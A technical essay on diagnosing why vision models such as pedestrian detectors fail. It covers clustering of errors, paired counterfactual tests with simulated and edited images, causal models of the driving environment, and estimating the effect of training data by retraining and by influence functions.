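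Both studies also retrained the networks on new images resembling the clusters, and accuracy rose, though this is weaker support for the clusters than it seems. With HUDD, the facial-landmark network improved from 45.0% to 75.2%, but it reached 73.8% when the researchers chose the extra images without using the clusters. Across the six networks, HUDD beat the better of two methods that didn't use the clusters by only 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points, so training on almost any suitable extra images would have produced most of the gain. Attaoui and colleagues also measured SAFE's improvement on the same test sets that had supplied the errors for clustering, so part of that gain may not carry over to new images.

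### Turning a cluster into a rule

An engineer has to work out what the images in a cluster have in common, and may notice that the heads are turned but overlook the shadow on the faces. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* (Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues, 2022) presents SEDE, a method meant to describe the common features automatically. SEDE starts with HUDD clusters of real photographs and uses a simulator to generate similar images. A search program varies the simulator's settings in three rounds. It looks first for varied images whose heatmaps fall inside the cluster, then for similar images that the network gets wrong, and finally, for each of those errors, a near-copy that the network gets right.

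A rule-learning program compares the settings of images the model got wrong with the settings of those it got right. It produces rules that anyone can check on new images. One rule predicts an error if the head is turned sideways by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned by more than 30 degrees and tilted by more than 60.

The search looks for varied images because the images from a narrow search can share accidental similarities. Fahmy and colleagues give the example of a search that gets stuck on blue-eyed people with their heads turned 45 degrees, although eye colour has no effect on the output. The near-copies also help rule out such similarities. If the same blue-eyed person appears in an image the model gets wrong and one it gets right, eye colour can't explain the difference.

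But near-copies can also hide a property that matters. If everyone in both sets is looking up, comparing the sets can't show whether looking up contributes to the errors. SEDE therefore adds to each rule the range of every setting that the rule-learner left out. The finished rule contains some conditions that separate errors from correct answers and others that only describe the images. An engineer should treat only the conditions that separate errors from correct answers as candidate causes.

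The researchers generated 500 new simulated images for each of 26 rules. For 25 of the rules, the network was significantly less accurate on these images than on random simulated ones. One head-position network's accuracy was 87% on random images and between 6% and 80% on images that fitted a rule. This is good evidence that the rules pick out difficult regions of the simulator, but the researchers did not test them on new photographs. All the real test photographs for the head-position networks showed the same person, so anything peculiar to that face was present in every error. SEDE also dropped five of the original 31 clusters because the search found no suitable images. In one of these, the cause may have been jewellery, which the simulator cannot draw.

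### Language models that propose the causes

More recent work speaks of "slice discovery". An error slice is a group of inputs that share some describable property and on which the model errs more than usual. In symbols, a group *S* is a slice if

$$E[\text{error} \mid S] - E[\text{error}] > \tau$$

where *E* is the average over the inputs and *τ* is a threshold chosen in advance. The averages include inputs that the model handled correctly. HUDD's variance measure compares errors only with other errors, so it cannot show whether a property is any more common among errors than elsewhere.

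Several methods find clusters first and then have a language model describe them. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool of this kind for object detectors. It notes that earlier methods based on image captions often gave high-level descriptions and overlooked subtler errors. A caption such as "people on a street" fits nearly every image a pedestrian detector is given.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, reverse the order and write the descriptions first. A language model receives a short account of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". This is much like an automated FMEA. A second model, which can process images as well as text, describes objects in a sample of the actual data, and the language model turns recurring features into further hypotheses. The image model then checks every hypothesis against individual objects, both those the detector got right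 and those it got wrong. From the strength *z* of its answers "yes" and "no" comes a score between 0 and 1:

$$c = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

If half-hidden objects are missed more often, errors should increase with an object's score for "half hidden". The method sorts the objects by score, measures how steeply errors rise within successive sections of the list, and keeps the hypothesis if the steepest rise exceeds a threshold.

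To test *GH-ESD*, Zhang and colleagues built a set of more than 12,000 images. Three experienced researchers defined 21 error patterns for the detection task, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these patterns and to a similar list for another task. *GH-ESD* scored 0.73 on precision at 10, the share of the ten top-ranked examples that belong to the right pattern, and the competing method scored 0.63.

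This is a useful advance, mainly because each candidate comes with a name and a comparison with correct cases. But the image model may also misjudge people who are hard to see, who are often the ones the detector misses. The method also judges each hypothesis by its steepest stretch, which may contain as few as five objects, so some hypotheses will pass by chance. Zhang and colleagues also tried a stricter correlation test that requires a strong association as well as 5% significance. The significance requirement alone would let through about five of every hundred hypotheses unrelated to the errors.

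### Choosing among the properties that a cluster shares

Images in a cluster nearly always share several properties, and people tend to name the one they notice first. Attaoui and colleagues asked 19 doctoral students to identify what the images from a cluster had in common. The students' answers were right 89% of the time with five images, 84% with ten and 74% with fifteen. The differences were not statistically significant, but the researchers suggest that a larger set is more likely to include images that don't fit, which may lead a viewer to choose the wrong property. The students also chose from a list of descriptions, which an engineer with a new cluster doesn't have.

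Suppose the pedestrian detector is tested on 20,000 pedestrians and misses 400 of them, or 2%. A clustering program groups 50 of the misses. An engineer notices wet roads, a red car in the background and hidden legs, and counts how often each occurs.

| Property | Misses in the cluster | People the detector found | Miss rate among everyone with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 45 of 50 (90%) | 17,640 of 19,600 (90%) | 360 of 18,000 (2%) |
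| Red car | 40 of 50 (80%) | 1,960 of 19,600 (10%) | 40 of 2,000 (2%) |
| Legs hidden | 45 of 50 (90%) | 540 of 19,600 (3%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |

The engineer can rule out the wet road by comparing the cluster with the people the detector found, because it had rained during most of the drives and so wet roads are common in both groups. This comparison doesn't rule out the red car, which is eight times as common in the cluster. But the program grouped these images partly because they all contained a red car, so the high figure reflects how it formed the cluster. For the last column, the engineer finds everyone in the whole test set who has a given property and counts how many of them the detector missed. By this measure, people near red cars are no harder to detect than anyone else.

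Hidden legs now look like a good candidate, though a confounder such as distance could still explain the figure. A team that tries 200 properties on the same 400 misses will also find a few that look important by chance. It should write down its definition of "legs hidden" and count again on errors it has not yet looked at, taken from different drives. At 30 images a second, neighbouring frames show the same person behind the same van, so splitting the frames at random would put near-duplicates in both the old and new sets. Whoever labels the new images should not know which people the detector missed, because it is easy to see an obstruction where one expects it.

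### How heatmaps can mislead

Engineers also use heatmaps directly, which colour the pixels that contributed most to an output. Fahmy and colleagues describe a network that labels most female doctors as nurses. The heatmaps highlight long hair, which might lead an engineer to discover that the training set contained too few female doctors. However, a heatmap shows only which pixels mattered, and the engineer has to work out why. Hair might be highlighted just as strongly in pictures of women the network correctly labels as doctors. An engineer should therefore make heatmaps for correct answers too, and then cover or change the highlighted area to see whether the output changes.

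The calculation can also miss a feature that caused an error by suppressing the right answer, because the version in HUDD counts only positive connections between neurons in ordinary layers. When a detector misses a pedestrian, there is no box and so no obvious output to trace back from. The engineer might start from the low score of a candidate box that the detector discarded, but a different starting point could produce a different map.

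*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) points out that heatmaps explain single images and don't identify weaknesses that run through a whole data set. The paper adds that such methods are not always robust or consistent. Clustering the heatmaps, as HUDD does, addresses the limitation to single images but not the lack of robustness and consistency. Burton treats heatmaps in a safety case as a supplement to more direct measurements, which seems about right.

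### Errors that form no cluster

A cause that has produced only one or two recorded errors leaves too few to group. In one SAFE analysis of the head-position network, DBSCAN needed nine images close together to start a cluster, so it would have treated eight similar errors apart from the rest as noise. HUDD places every error image in a cluster, so it may group an unusual image with largely unrelated ones. Fahmy and colleagues acknowledge that some clusters are so mixed that no common cause is apparent.

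We can learn little from published scores about errors that fit none of the defined patterns. When Zhang and colleagues built their test set, they replaced the detector's output with the correct answer wherever it made such an error. This makes scoring cleaner, but it removes the stray errors that a real team would have to deal with.

The head-position network was wrong more than half the time, so the clustering program had many errors to group. A detector that is nearly good enough to sell makes far fewer. The one in the first example missed 40 people in 20,000 images, and 40 misses can form at most four clusters of nine or more. The person in the carnival costume would probably not be in any of them.

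An engineer can still look through the leftover images and rerun the clustering with a lower minimum cluster size to see whether small groups appear. The FMEA table may already list a cause that fits. If not, the engineer can list what is unusual about a single miss and search the unlabelled footage for other people with the same property, including those the detector found. The search will find hundreds of people in dark coats, but perhaps none in carnival costumes.

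### What a usable candidate looks like

To be testable, a candidate cause has to be a property that someone can measure in an image without knowing what the detector did with it. "Cluster 7" and "difficult urban scenes" don't meet this requirement. Whoever proposes the candidate also has to predict how much the property changes the error rate, and compared with what.

For the invented detector, a usable version would be: "The detector misses about 40% of people within 40 metres when something hides their legs below the knee, and about 0.2% when their legs are in view, so uncovering the legs and changing nothing else should let it find most of the people it missed." If the detector still misses them with their legs in view, the team should drop this candidate and check what else those people had in common.

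## Testing a candidate cause by changing the input

When a parked car hides someone's legs, running the detector on that image can't show what it would have done with the legs in view. The footage may show the same person clear of the car two seconds later, but by then they are closer to the camera and the background has changed. To test whether the hidden legs caused the error, the team has to make a second version of the image that differs only in whether the legs are visible.

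Changing the input can test any property that someone can add to a scene or remove. Suppose the engineers notice that several people the detector missed in the rain were holding umbrellas low over their heads. The cause might be the hidden heads, the rain, or the dark coats people wear in bad weather.

### Running a paired test

1. Define the property and its levels. "Umbrella" is too vague, because a clear umbrella leaves the head visible. The team might compare an opaque umbrella that hides the whole head with no umbrella at all. The correct answer must be the same for both versions, and here it is, because more than a third of the person remains visible.
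2. Choose the scenes without looking at how the detector handles them. In a set made up only of misses, a change can only turn misses into detections, so even a meaningless one will seem to help.
3. Make two versions of each scene, with the same person, position, light and background.
4. Run the same trained detector on both, with the same settings and the same rule for what counts as finding the person.
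5. Count the pairs in which the result changed, separately for each direction.
6. Check that the images are realistic, and look for the same effect in recorded data.

The near-copies that Fahmy and colleagues generate for SEDE are also pairs, but their search may change any setting that turns an error into a correct answer. In a paired test, a team changes one property chosen in advance and also keeps the pairs in which the result stays the same.

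### Four hundred scenes with and without an umbrella

Suppose the team renders 400 rainy street scenes in a simulator, each with one pedestrian 25 to 40 metres away. These scenes are harder than the ordinary test set, so the detector misses quite a few pedestrians even when they have no umbrellas.

| | Found without umbrella | Missed without umbrella | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found with umbrella | 352 | 6 | 358 |
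| Missed with umbrella | 30 | 12 | 42 |
| Total | 382 | 18 | 400 |

The detector misses 42 people with the umbrella (10.5%) and 18 without it (4.5%), so the umbrella raises the miss rate by an average of 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 9 points. The team doesn't need to adjust for distance or lighting, because both are the same in the two versions of each scene. These results apply only to rainy scenes at that range, not to the whole ODD. If one pedestrian in fifty held an umbrella this low, and the effect were the same everywhere, umbrellas would add only 0.12 points to the overall miss rate.

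McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, shows whether chance could explain the difference. It uses only the 36 pairs in which the result changed. If the umbrella had no average effect, we would expect about 18 changes in each direction. With *b* = 30 pairs missed only with the umbrella and *c* = 6 missed only without it,

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{24^2}{36} = 16$$

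A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and fewer than one test in 10,000 would reach 16 by chance alone. The statistic measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect. Ten times as many scenes with the same proportions would give a statistic of 160 but the same 6-point effect. The test also assumes that the pairs are independent, so ten frames of the same pedestrian shouldn't count as ten scenes.

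The detector missed the person in 42 scenes with the umbrella. In 30 of them, or 71%, it found the person once the umbrella was removed, so the umbrella was necessary for those misses. In the other 12, it missed the person either way, so something else was enough to cause the miss. The umbrella might have been enough too, but the team can find out only by removing the other cause. The epidemiologists' formula 1 − 1/RR would give only 57%, because it offsets the 30 misses by six scenes in which the umbrella prevented a miss, perhaps by standing out against a dark wall.

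The 71% may be too high. Some people's scores are so close to the detector's threshold that almost any change to the image will flip the result. Such flips should go in both directions about equally often, so if they account for the six reversals, they may also account for about six of the 30 misses.

The umbrella also turned only 30 of 382 detections (about 8%) into misses. Hiding the head is usually not enough to make this detector miss someone, so the team should look for what else those 30 scenes have in common.

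### Four ways to make the pairs

The team could also have staged the scenes with real people, edited photographs, or covered the heads in existing images with grey patches.

| Method | Control | Realism | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged physical test | Partial, because light, weather and posture vary between runs | High, with a real camera and real light | High for every pair |
| Simulation | Nearly complete for anything the simulator has a setting for | Limited by its graphics and its stock of objects | High to set up, low per pair |
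| Generative editing of photographs | Partial, because the editor may change other things | Often good, but unreliable for faces and fine detail | Low per pair, plus the time to check each one |
| Simple perturbation, such as a grey patch or blur | Exact for every pixel | Usually low | Almost nothing |

Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti describe physical testing as limited in controllability, observability and repeatability. On a test track, the team can't control whether the sun is low when it rains, and it may not be able to measure how much light reaches the pedestrian's coat when the camera takes the image. Tests are also hard to repeat exactly because an actor never walks in quite the same way twice. If the detector finds the actor in one run and misses them in the next, the cause may be the umbrella or the length of a stride.

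A simulator can repeat a scene exactly. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) used this in CARLA, a driving simulator, to run every scenario with each of two cars, a Lincoln and a BMW. A good driving system should drive equally well in both, so changing the car should not affect traffic infractions. One comparison found no significant effect, but another indicated that the system drove worse in the BMW. A change that should make no difference is worth including in any set of paired tests, because an unexpected effect can reveal a problem with the system or the simulator.

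Simple perturbations are a good start. If a grey patch over the head makes no difference in any scene, the team may decide to spend its money on another candidate. But a grey rectangle above a pair of shoulders never appears in real road images, so if the patch does make a difference, that would not show that umbrellas do too.

Generative editing changes a real photograph according to a written instruction. *SparseWAM* (2026), which describes a driving model, includes 400 pairs of original and edited images for each of four changes: removing the car in front, inserting a pedestrian, turning day into night, and adding rain. The pedestrian instruction is to put a person on the road ahead and keep everything else the same, but the editor doesn't always follow it.

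### Thirteen models tested on edited photographs

*Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 13 segmentation models, which assign every pixel in an image to a class such as "bus" or "horse". One AI model describes a photograph, and another changes a single attribute in the description, such as the colour of a horse. A diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step, redraws the photograph to fit the new description. For changes of colour or material, a mask confines the edit to the chosen object. The outlines stay the same, so the original labels still apply.

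The study also includes a control, similar to a sham operation in medicine. The researchers add noise to each photograph and have the diffusion model redraw it from the unchanged description. Any loss of accuracy then comes from the redrawing, not from a change in the attribute. The scores below are averaged over the 13 models and measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap, with 100 being a perfect match. Pascal-EA and COCO-EA are sets of edited images that the researchers made from two standard photo collections.

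| Version | Pascal-EA | Change from sham | COCO-EA | Change from sham |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 84.43 | | 44.58 | |
| Sham edit | 83.19 | | 43.89 | |
| New colour | 80.47 | −2.72 | 41.92 | −1.97 |
| New weather | 79.64 | −3.55 | 37.47 | −6.42 |
| New style, such as a painting | 76.15 | −7.04 | 35.59 | −8.30 |
| New material | 60.04 | −23.15 | 39.15 | −4.74 |

On Pascal-EA, redrawing alone lowers the score by 1.24 points. Yin and colleagues call this negligible compared with the effects of the attributes, which is fair for material but less so for colour. If we compared the recoloured images with the originals, colour would appear to lower the score by 3.96 points, but almost a third of that drop would come from the redrawing.

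The study concludes that all the models are more vulnerable to changes of material than to other changes of appearance. The averages on Pascal-EA support this, but on COCO-EA, changes of weather and style both lowered scores more than changes of material did. The effect of material also varies by model. On Pascal-EA, new materials lowered one model's score by about 14 points and another's by about 32. An engineer therefore can't assume that the most harmful property in a published ranking is also the most harmful for a different detector on different streets.

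Yin and colleagues also moved objects within the images. The average score on the Pascal images fell from 72.76 to 70.92 when objects were moved a short distance, and to 69.45 when they were moved farther. An effect that grows with the size of the change is better evidence than a single difference, although larger edits may also leave more visible traces.

### Edits that change more than they should

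*SparseWAM* warns that generative editing can fail silently, for example by leaving part of a removed car visible or by altering the road layout. Two people therefore checked every edited image to confirm that the intended change was complete, that the road, other road users and viewpoint were unchanged, and that the image looked like a photograph without obvious artefacts.

A program can do part of this work. In *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026), an object detector and a segmentation model mark the region the edit should affect. The program then requires enough change inside the region and very little outside it, while allowing for small shifts of the whole image. This check would catch an editor that adds an umbrella and also repaints the shop behind it, but not one that gives the pedestrian's shoulders a strange texture within the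 marked region.

Automatic filters can also remove the effect the team is looking for. Yin and colleagues use a separate segmentation model to find faulty areas. They exclude pixels where that model's loss, a measure of its error, is more than twice or less than half the usual value for the class. But an edit that makes an object harder to recognise also raises the loss. They acknowledge this and set the limits with it in mind. A team that uses such a filter should report results with and without it.

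Diffusion models sometimes fail to preserve the facial details of humans and animals when editing images, so Yin and colleagues excluded images of living subjects facing the camera. A pedestrian detector has to find people who face the camera, so anyone testing one with edited photographs will need to check faces carefully or rely more on simulation.

A suitable sham edit for the umbrella would redraw the pedestrian's head and shoulders without adding anything. If the detector then misses many people it found in the original photographs, the redrawing is causing those misses. The sham should cover the same area as the real edit, since redrawing a small patch may cause fewer misses than redrawing a large one.

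### Properties that change together

A sham edit can't help when the intended change brings another change with it. Yin and colleagues give the example of an editor that turns an object brown when asked to make it wooden. The 23-point drop for new materials on Pascal-EA could therefore be partly due to colour. Since new colours alone lowered performance by less than 3 points, colour probably explains only a small part of that drop, unless some colours cause a much larger drop than the average.

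Changing one simulator setting can change several properties of the image. Adding an umbrella to a scene hides the person's head, but it also changes the arm position and adds a large dark shape to the outline. To test whether the hidden head matters, the team can render each scene a third time with a clear umbrella held in the same position. Suppose the detector misses 18 people without an umbrella, 42 with the opaque one and 20 with the clear one. Most of the effect then comes from hiding the head. If it instead misses 40 with the clear umbrella, the arm or the outline is the more likely cause, and new training images of people with hidden heads might do little good.

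Sometimes no such third version is available. *BodyBridge* (2026) compares ways of turning simulated road users into realistic images for training detectors, and finds that detection is linked to how accurately the images preserve body poses. The amount of added data, the choice of frames and the labelled boxes were the same throughout, so these can't explain the differences between the detectors. But other visual properties may have varied with pose accuracy, so the paper describes its result as an association and not as a causal effect. Many published comparisons of edited images would benefit from the same caution.

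### From simulated streets to real ones

A detector may behave differently on simulated images because they look different from real ones. *BodyBridge* notes that unprocessed simulator images have exactly the right body poses but look very unlike the real driving images in KITTI. Yin and colleagues compared sets of bad-weather images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how far apart two sets of images are in the features a neural network extracts from them. A lower score means the sets are more alike. For rain, a simulated set scored 242 and their edited photographs scored 143. For fog, the scores were 273 and 137. For night, they were 274 and 187, but an older generative method did better than both, with 154.

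These scores probably overstate the advantage of editing. The edited images started as real photographs, whereas the simulator generated its streets from scratch. The reference photographs also showed normal weather, so an editing method could improve its score by adding too little rain. A lower FID also does not guarantee that a pedestrian detector will respond to a simulated umbrella as it does to a real one.

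In a paired test, the gap between simulated and real scenes matters only if it changes the measured effect. If the simulator's flat lighting makes the detector miss an extra 2% of people in both versions of the scenes, those misses cancel out when the team subtracts one rate from the other. But if the simulated umbrellas are too uniform, or the raindrops on them never reflect light, the effect itself may be wrong. The team can check this by staging 20 or 30 of the scenes with real people and umbrellas, rebuilding them in the simulator, and comparing the umbrella's effect in both settings, not just the overall miss rates. With so few scenes, the check would reveal only a large disagreement.

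*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* applies a similar approach to stop-sign detection. Most of its results come from the CARLA simulator, with recordings from a real test vehicle as a qualitative check. This check can reveal that a simulated effect is absent on the road, but it can't establish that the effect is the same size there.

Recorded data provide another check. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared how often pedestrian detectors missed people with a body part hidden and people with the same part in view. On average, the miss rate was 4.7 percentage points higher when part of the head was hidden, 12.2 points higher for the upper body and 21.1 points higher for the lower body. These differences are correlations and may have other causes. People whose legs are hidden often stand behind vehicles, and they may also be further away or in more crowded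 streets. Still, the differences make both of the invented team's candidates more plausible and suggest testing hidden legs before hidden heads.

If the simulated result carries over to the team's own recordings, removing the umbrella from real images of missed people should let the detector find about 71% of them, provided that the scenes are similar. An editor would have to invent the head that the umbrella hid, so the team should try several different heads for each image. If the detector finds only 10% of the people, either the umbrella's effect is larger in the simulator than in real images, or something else is causing the misses on real streets.

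### Combinations of conditions

A paired test measures the effect of one property under the conditions in the chosen scenes. All 400 umbrella scenes had rain, so the test doesn't measure the effect of a sunshade on a bright day. An umbrella might also cause most of its misses at dusk and none at noon.

Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, calculate effects of this kind for a perception system with two sensors, using illustrative numbers rather than data from a real system. Heavy occlusion, where something largely hides the object, makes the system about 4 times as likely to miss it. Dense traffic without any occlusion makes a miss about 8 times as likely, and dense traffic with heavy occlusion makes it about 32 times as likely.

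The two effects multiply because occlusion mainly affects one sensor and traffic the other, and the system usually misses an object only when both sensors miss it. An engineer who tested each condition separately and added the effects would expect about 11 times the original rate, which is far too low.

The team can fix this by varying both properties within each scene. For the umbrella and dusk, this means four versions: neither, the umbrella alone, dusk alone, and both. The team can then see whether the umbrella's effect at dusk differs from its effect by day. The number of versions grows quickly with the number of properties. Ten properties with two levels each have 1,024 combinations, or 409,600 images for 400 scenes. If the team tests only single properties and pairs, it needs 56 versions of each scene, or 22,400 images. A simulator can manage that many, but the set would miss any error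 that occurs only when three properties are present together.

Some combinations matter because of what happens after detection. Rain can make a sign harder to detect and also require the car to detect it from further away, because the car needs more distance to stop. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* calculates that a car travelling at 48 km/h, with a one-second reaction time, needs about 26 metres to stop on dry asphalt and about 51 metres on wet asphalt. A test that counts only missed detections would not measure this difference in stopping distance.

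### Causal models of the operating environment

No team can render every combination, and some properties are hard to change. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti propose using causal models of the environment to deal with the limits of physical testing. Such a model is a causal diagram with numbers or rules for each arrow. For example, a diagram might have arrows from rain to umbrellas, a darker street and drops on the lens. A test designer can see from it that comparing recorded people with and without umbrellas would also compare wet days with dry ones, and that the rain should be kept fixed when adding the umbrella.

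Gansch and colleagues use an illustrative detector to show how a correlation can mislead an engineer who has no causal model. The detector misses 5.5% of objects overall, and their tables imply that it misses only about 4.8% of brightly lit ones. The rate is lower for bright scenes because they are mostly sunny, and sunny weather makes detection easier. If every scene were brightly lit and the weather stayed the same, the detector would miss about 5.9%. An engineer relying on the correlation might have the software brighten dark images and leave bright ones alone, which raises the miss rate to 5.66%. Moving images towards medium brightness, a remedy based on the causal model, lowers it to 5.39%.

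Engineers can also use the model to separate the ways a condition causes harm. In the two-sensor example, dense traffic hides objects from one sensor and disturbs the other directly. Gansch and colleagues attribute about 82% of the effect of dense traffic to the direct disturbance and 2% to the hidden objects. The rest arises only when both occur together. An engineer trying to make the system safer in dense traffic should therefore start with the second sensor.

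A safety case often has to state how safety changes when visibility itself gets worse, as Zou (2026) points out in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*. *Structural Causal World Models for Safety Assurance of AI-based Autonomy* (Zou, Stefanakos and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2026) proposes a formal model of the conditions under which a system can operate safely. The model combines causal links with probabilities and explicit rules. Engineers could use it to trace hazards, derive safety requirements and design runtime monitors. The paper illustrates the method with examples from automated driving.

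These models are promising, but the evidence for them is still thin. Gansch and colleagues say their approach needs validation on data from an actual system. In their preferred method, experts draw the arrows and data is used only to estimate the numbers. If the experts leave out an arrow, perhaps because nobody thought rain affects how people hold their heads, the calculation can produce a precise but wrong answer. Paired tests are a good way to check individual arrows. If the model predicts that an umbrella adds 1 percentage point to the miss rate in rain, but the 400 scenes show an increase of 6 points, the team should find out why before using the model to predict untested combinations.

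## Tracing an error to the training data and the model's internals

In the 400 rendered scenes, a low opaque umbrella made the detector miss more people, mostly by hiding their heads. The scenes can't show why this detector has trouble with hidden heads. The training set may contain too few examples. The annotators who drew the boxes on the training images may have skipped people under umbrellas. Or the software may shrink the images too much before the network processes them. To find out, the team has to train new detectors or alter signals inside the existing one.

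### Retraining with the gap filled

Suppose the training set shows 80,000 pedestrians, and only 60 of them hold low umbrellas. The team photographs 2,000 more and wants to know whether adding them improves the detector. A single training run can't show this reliably, because training is partly random. A number called the seed sets the network's starting parameters and the order of the images, so two seeds produce two different detectors from the same data. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that this randomness makes retraining without a single example a noisy measure of that example's effect, and that researchers should average over it. The team therefore trains five detectors on each data set, with and without the new photographs.

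The experiment also needs a control, because any 2,000 new photographs of wet streets might help. When Fahmy and colleagues retrained their networks, extra images chosen without using the error clusters produced most of the same improvement. So the team makes a third data set by adding 2,000 photographs of people without umbrellas on the same rainy streets. The team trains all 15 detectors for the same number of steps and tests them on the same 400 pairs of scenes.

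| Training set | Missed with umbrella | Missed without | Average effect of umbrella | Range over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.4% | 4.6% | 5.8 points | 4.4 to 7.1 |
| Original + 2,000 people without umbrellas | 8.1% | 3.5% | 4.6 points | 3.4 to 5.9 |
| Original + 2,000 people with umbrellas | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 points | 0.4 to 2.2 |

The umbrella photographs reduce the effect by 4.5 points and the control photographs reduce it by 1.2, so only about 3.3 points come from the umbrellas themselves. If the team had trained only one detector per data set, they might have compared an original detector at 4.4 points with a control detector at 5.9 and concluded that photographs of rainy streets increase the effect.

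The team can use the same design in reverse if it suspects that some training examples are harmful. It removes those examples, retrains over several seeds, and compares the results with those from removing the same number of examples at random.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

Often nobody knows which examples to suspect. Leaving out each of the 80,000 pedestrians in turn, with five seeds each, would take 400,000 training runs. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) calls retraining the gold standard for judging claims about training data, but says that even thousands of such runs would take too much computation. Researchers have therefore developed data-attribution methods, which estimate how each training example affects a given output.

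Most of them build on the influence function. Give each training example *i* a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* that multiplies its contribution to training. The weight is normally 1, and a weight of 0 removes the example. Let *f*(**w**) be the trained model's loss, its measure of error, on one test image. Then

$$f(\mathbf{w}) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1)$$

where *f*(**1**) is the loss after training on the full set. The derivative is the influence of example *i*, the rate at which the loss would change if training gave that example slightly more weight. In words, the predicted loss is the present loss plus each example's influence times the change in its weight. If the loss on one missed person is 2.0 and the influences of 300 suspect examples add up to 0.6, the formula predicts that removing all 300 would lower the loss to 1.4.

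Examples missing from the training data can't be weighted. For these, *CUPID* (2025), which applies influence functions to robot training data, gives a corresponding estimate of how the output would change if one were added. The team could use it to estimate the effect of adding one umbrella photograph before paying for 2,000.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, describes a later method called "datamodels". Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, then fit a linear regression that predicts a model's output from which examples were included. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. TRAK, a successor that needs less computation, treats a trained network as if it were linear, compresses its gradients by random projection, and averages over a few models.

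### How well the estimates match retraining

To test an attribution method, researchers remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain the model after each removal, and compare the actual losses with those the method predicted. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) retrains several times for each subset to average out the randomness. The usual score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the method puts the subsets in the right order and about 0 if it does no better than guessing.

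Older methods do badly on this test. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) removed random 1% subsets of a standard collection of small photographs and found that the older methods' predictions had a correlation of only 0.25 with the actual results. Their own method, which computes the influence exactly by working backwards through every step of the training run, reached 0.96. On a fine-tuned language model with two billion parameters, their method reached 0.97, while the older methods did no better than guessing.

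Ilyas and Engstrom succeed partly because they fix the seed and the order of the data and predict how one particular model would have turned out, whereas most methods predict how a newly trained model would behave on average. A safety case needs a prediction for the particular model if it makes a claim about the network installed in the car, though a team planning its next round of photographs probably cares more about the average.

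The method's predictions get worse as the share of training examples removed rises towards 20%, because a straight line no longer describes the effect well. The tests also removed examples at random, while the pedestrian team would remove a group of similar images, the effect of which may be harder to predict. Tracing each test image takes three to five times as much computing as training the model. If one training run takes a week, tracing 40 misses separately would take 120 to 200 weeks of computing.

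*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces that computation. A single backward pass can measure influence on a weighted combination of several predictions, so the method estimates the influences for all the predictions from a limited number of well-chosen combinations. This should suit a team that wants to know what its 40 misses have in common, since one pass can already trace their total loss to the training data.

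The details of training matter a great deal. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared estimates of a training example's effect with the results of retraining with that example left out of one step. Existing trajectory-based methods assume a simple training algorithm, but most modern models use one called AdamW. The researchers corrected this mismatch and tried several learning rates, which control how far each step moves the parameters.

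| Model and data | Older method, highest to lowest learning rate | Corrected method, highest to lowest learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network, handwritten digits | 0.075 to 0.715 | 0.205 to 0.786 |
| Convolutional network, handwritten digits | 0.015 to 0.526 | 0.090 to 0.791 |
| GPT-2, encyclopedia text | 0.372 to 0.480 | 0.734 to 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.156 to 0.330 | 0.276 to 0.665 |

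The correction helps everywhere, but the same method can be nearly useless at one learning rate and quite good at another. None of these experiments involved an object detector. A manufacturer should check influence scores against some retraining runs of its own network before citing them.

This check is needed even with perfect records of where the data came from. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models whose training data comes from a controllable generator, so the origin of every training task is known. It still distinguishes a plausible association with a data source from an attribution that holds up when researchers change the training set. Influence scores are a good way for the pedestrian team to choose which images to remove or collect, and the team can then test that choice by retraining.

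### Why a successful fix leaves the cause open

Adding the 2,000 umbrella photographs may fix a weakness that wasn't caused by a shortage of such photographs, just as aspirin can cure a headache that wasn't caused by a shortage of aspirin.

If the annotators had left 300 people under umbrellas without boxes, training would have taught the network to treat people under umbrellas as background. The new photographs, with correct boxes, would outnumber the bad ones and largely correct the error, and the table above would look the same. But the team would have paid for new photographs when it could have added the 300 missing boxes. It would also have overlooked whatever else those annotators skipped, perhaps people behind pushchairs.

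The team can separate these explanations by training another five detectors with the 300 labels corrected and no new photographs. If the umbrella's effect disappears, the labels were the problem. To test whether shrinking the images was the problem, the team can train on the original data at a higher resolution. If several repairs work equally well, the team should not claim that the shortage of umbrella photographs was *the* cause, but it can still say that more of them would have prevented the weakness.

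The team can also try to produce a similar weakness on purpose. If the detector reliably detects people in large hats, the team can remove all but 60 examples of them from the training set and retrain. If the new detectors start missing people in hats, a shortage of that size can evidently cause this kind of weakness. If they don't, the shortage of umbrellas looks less convincing as an explanation.

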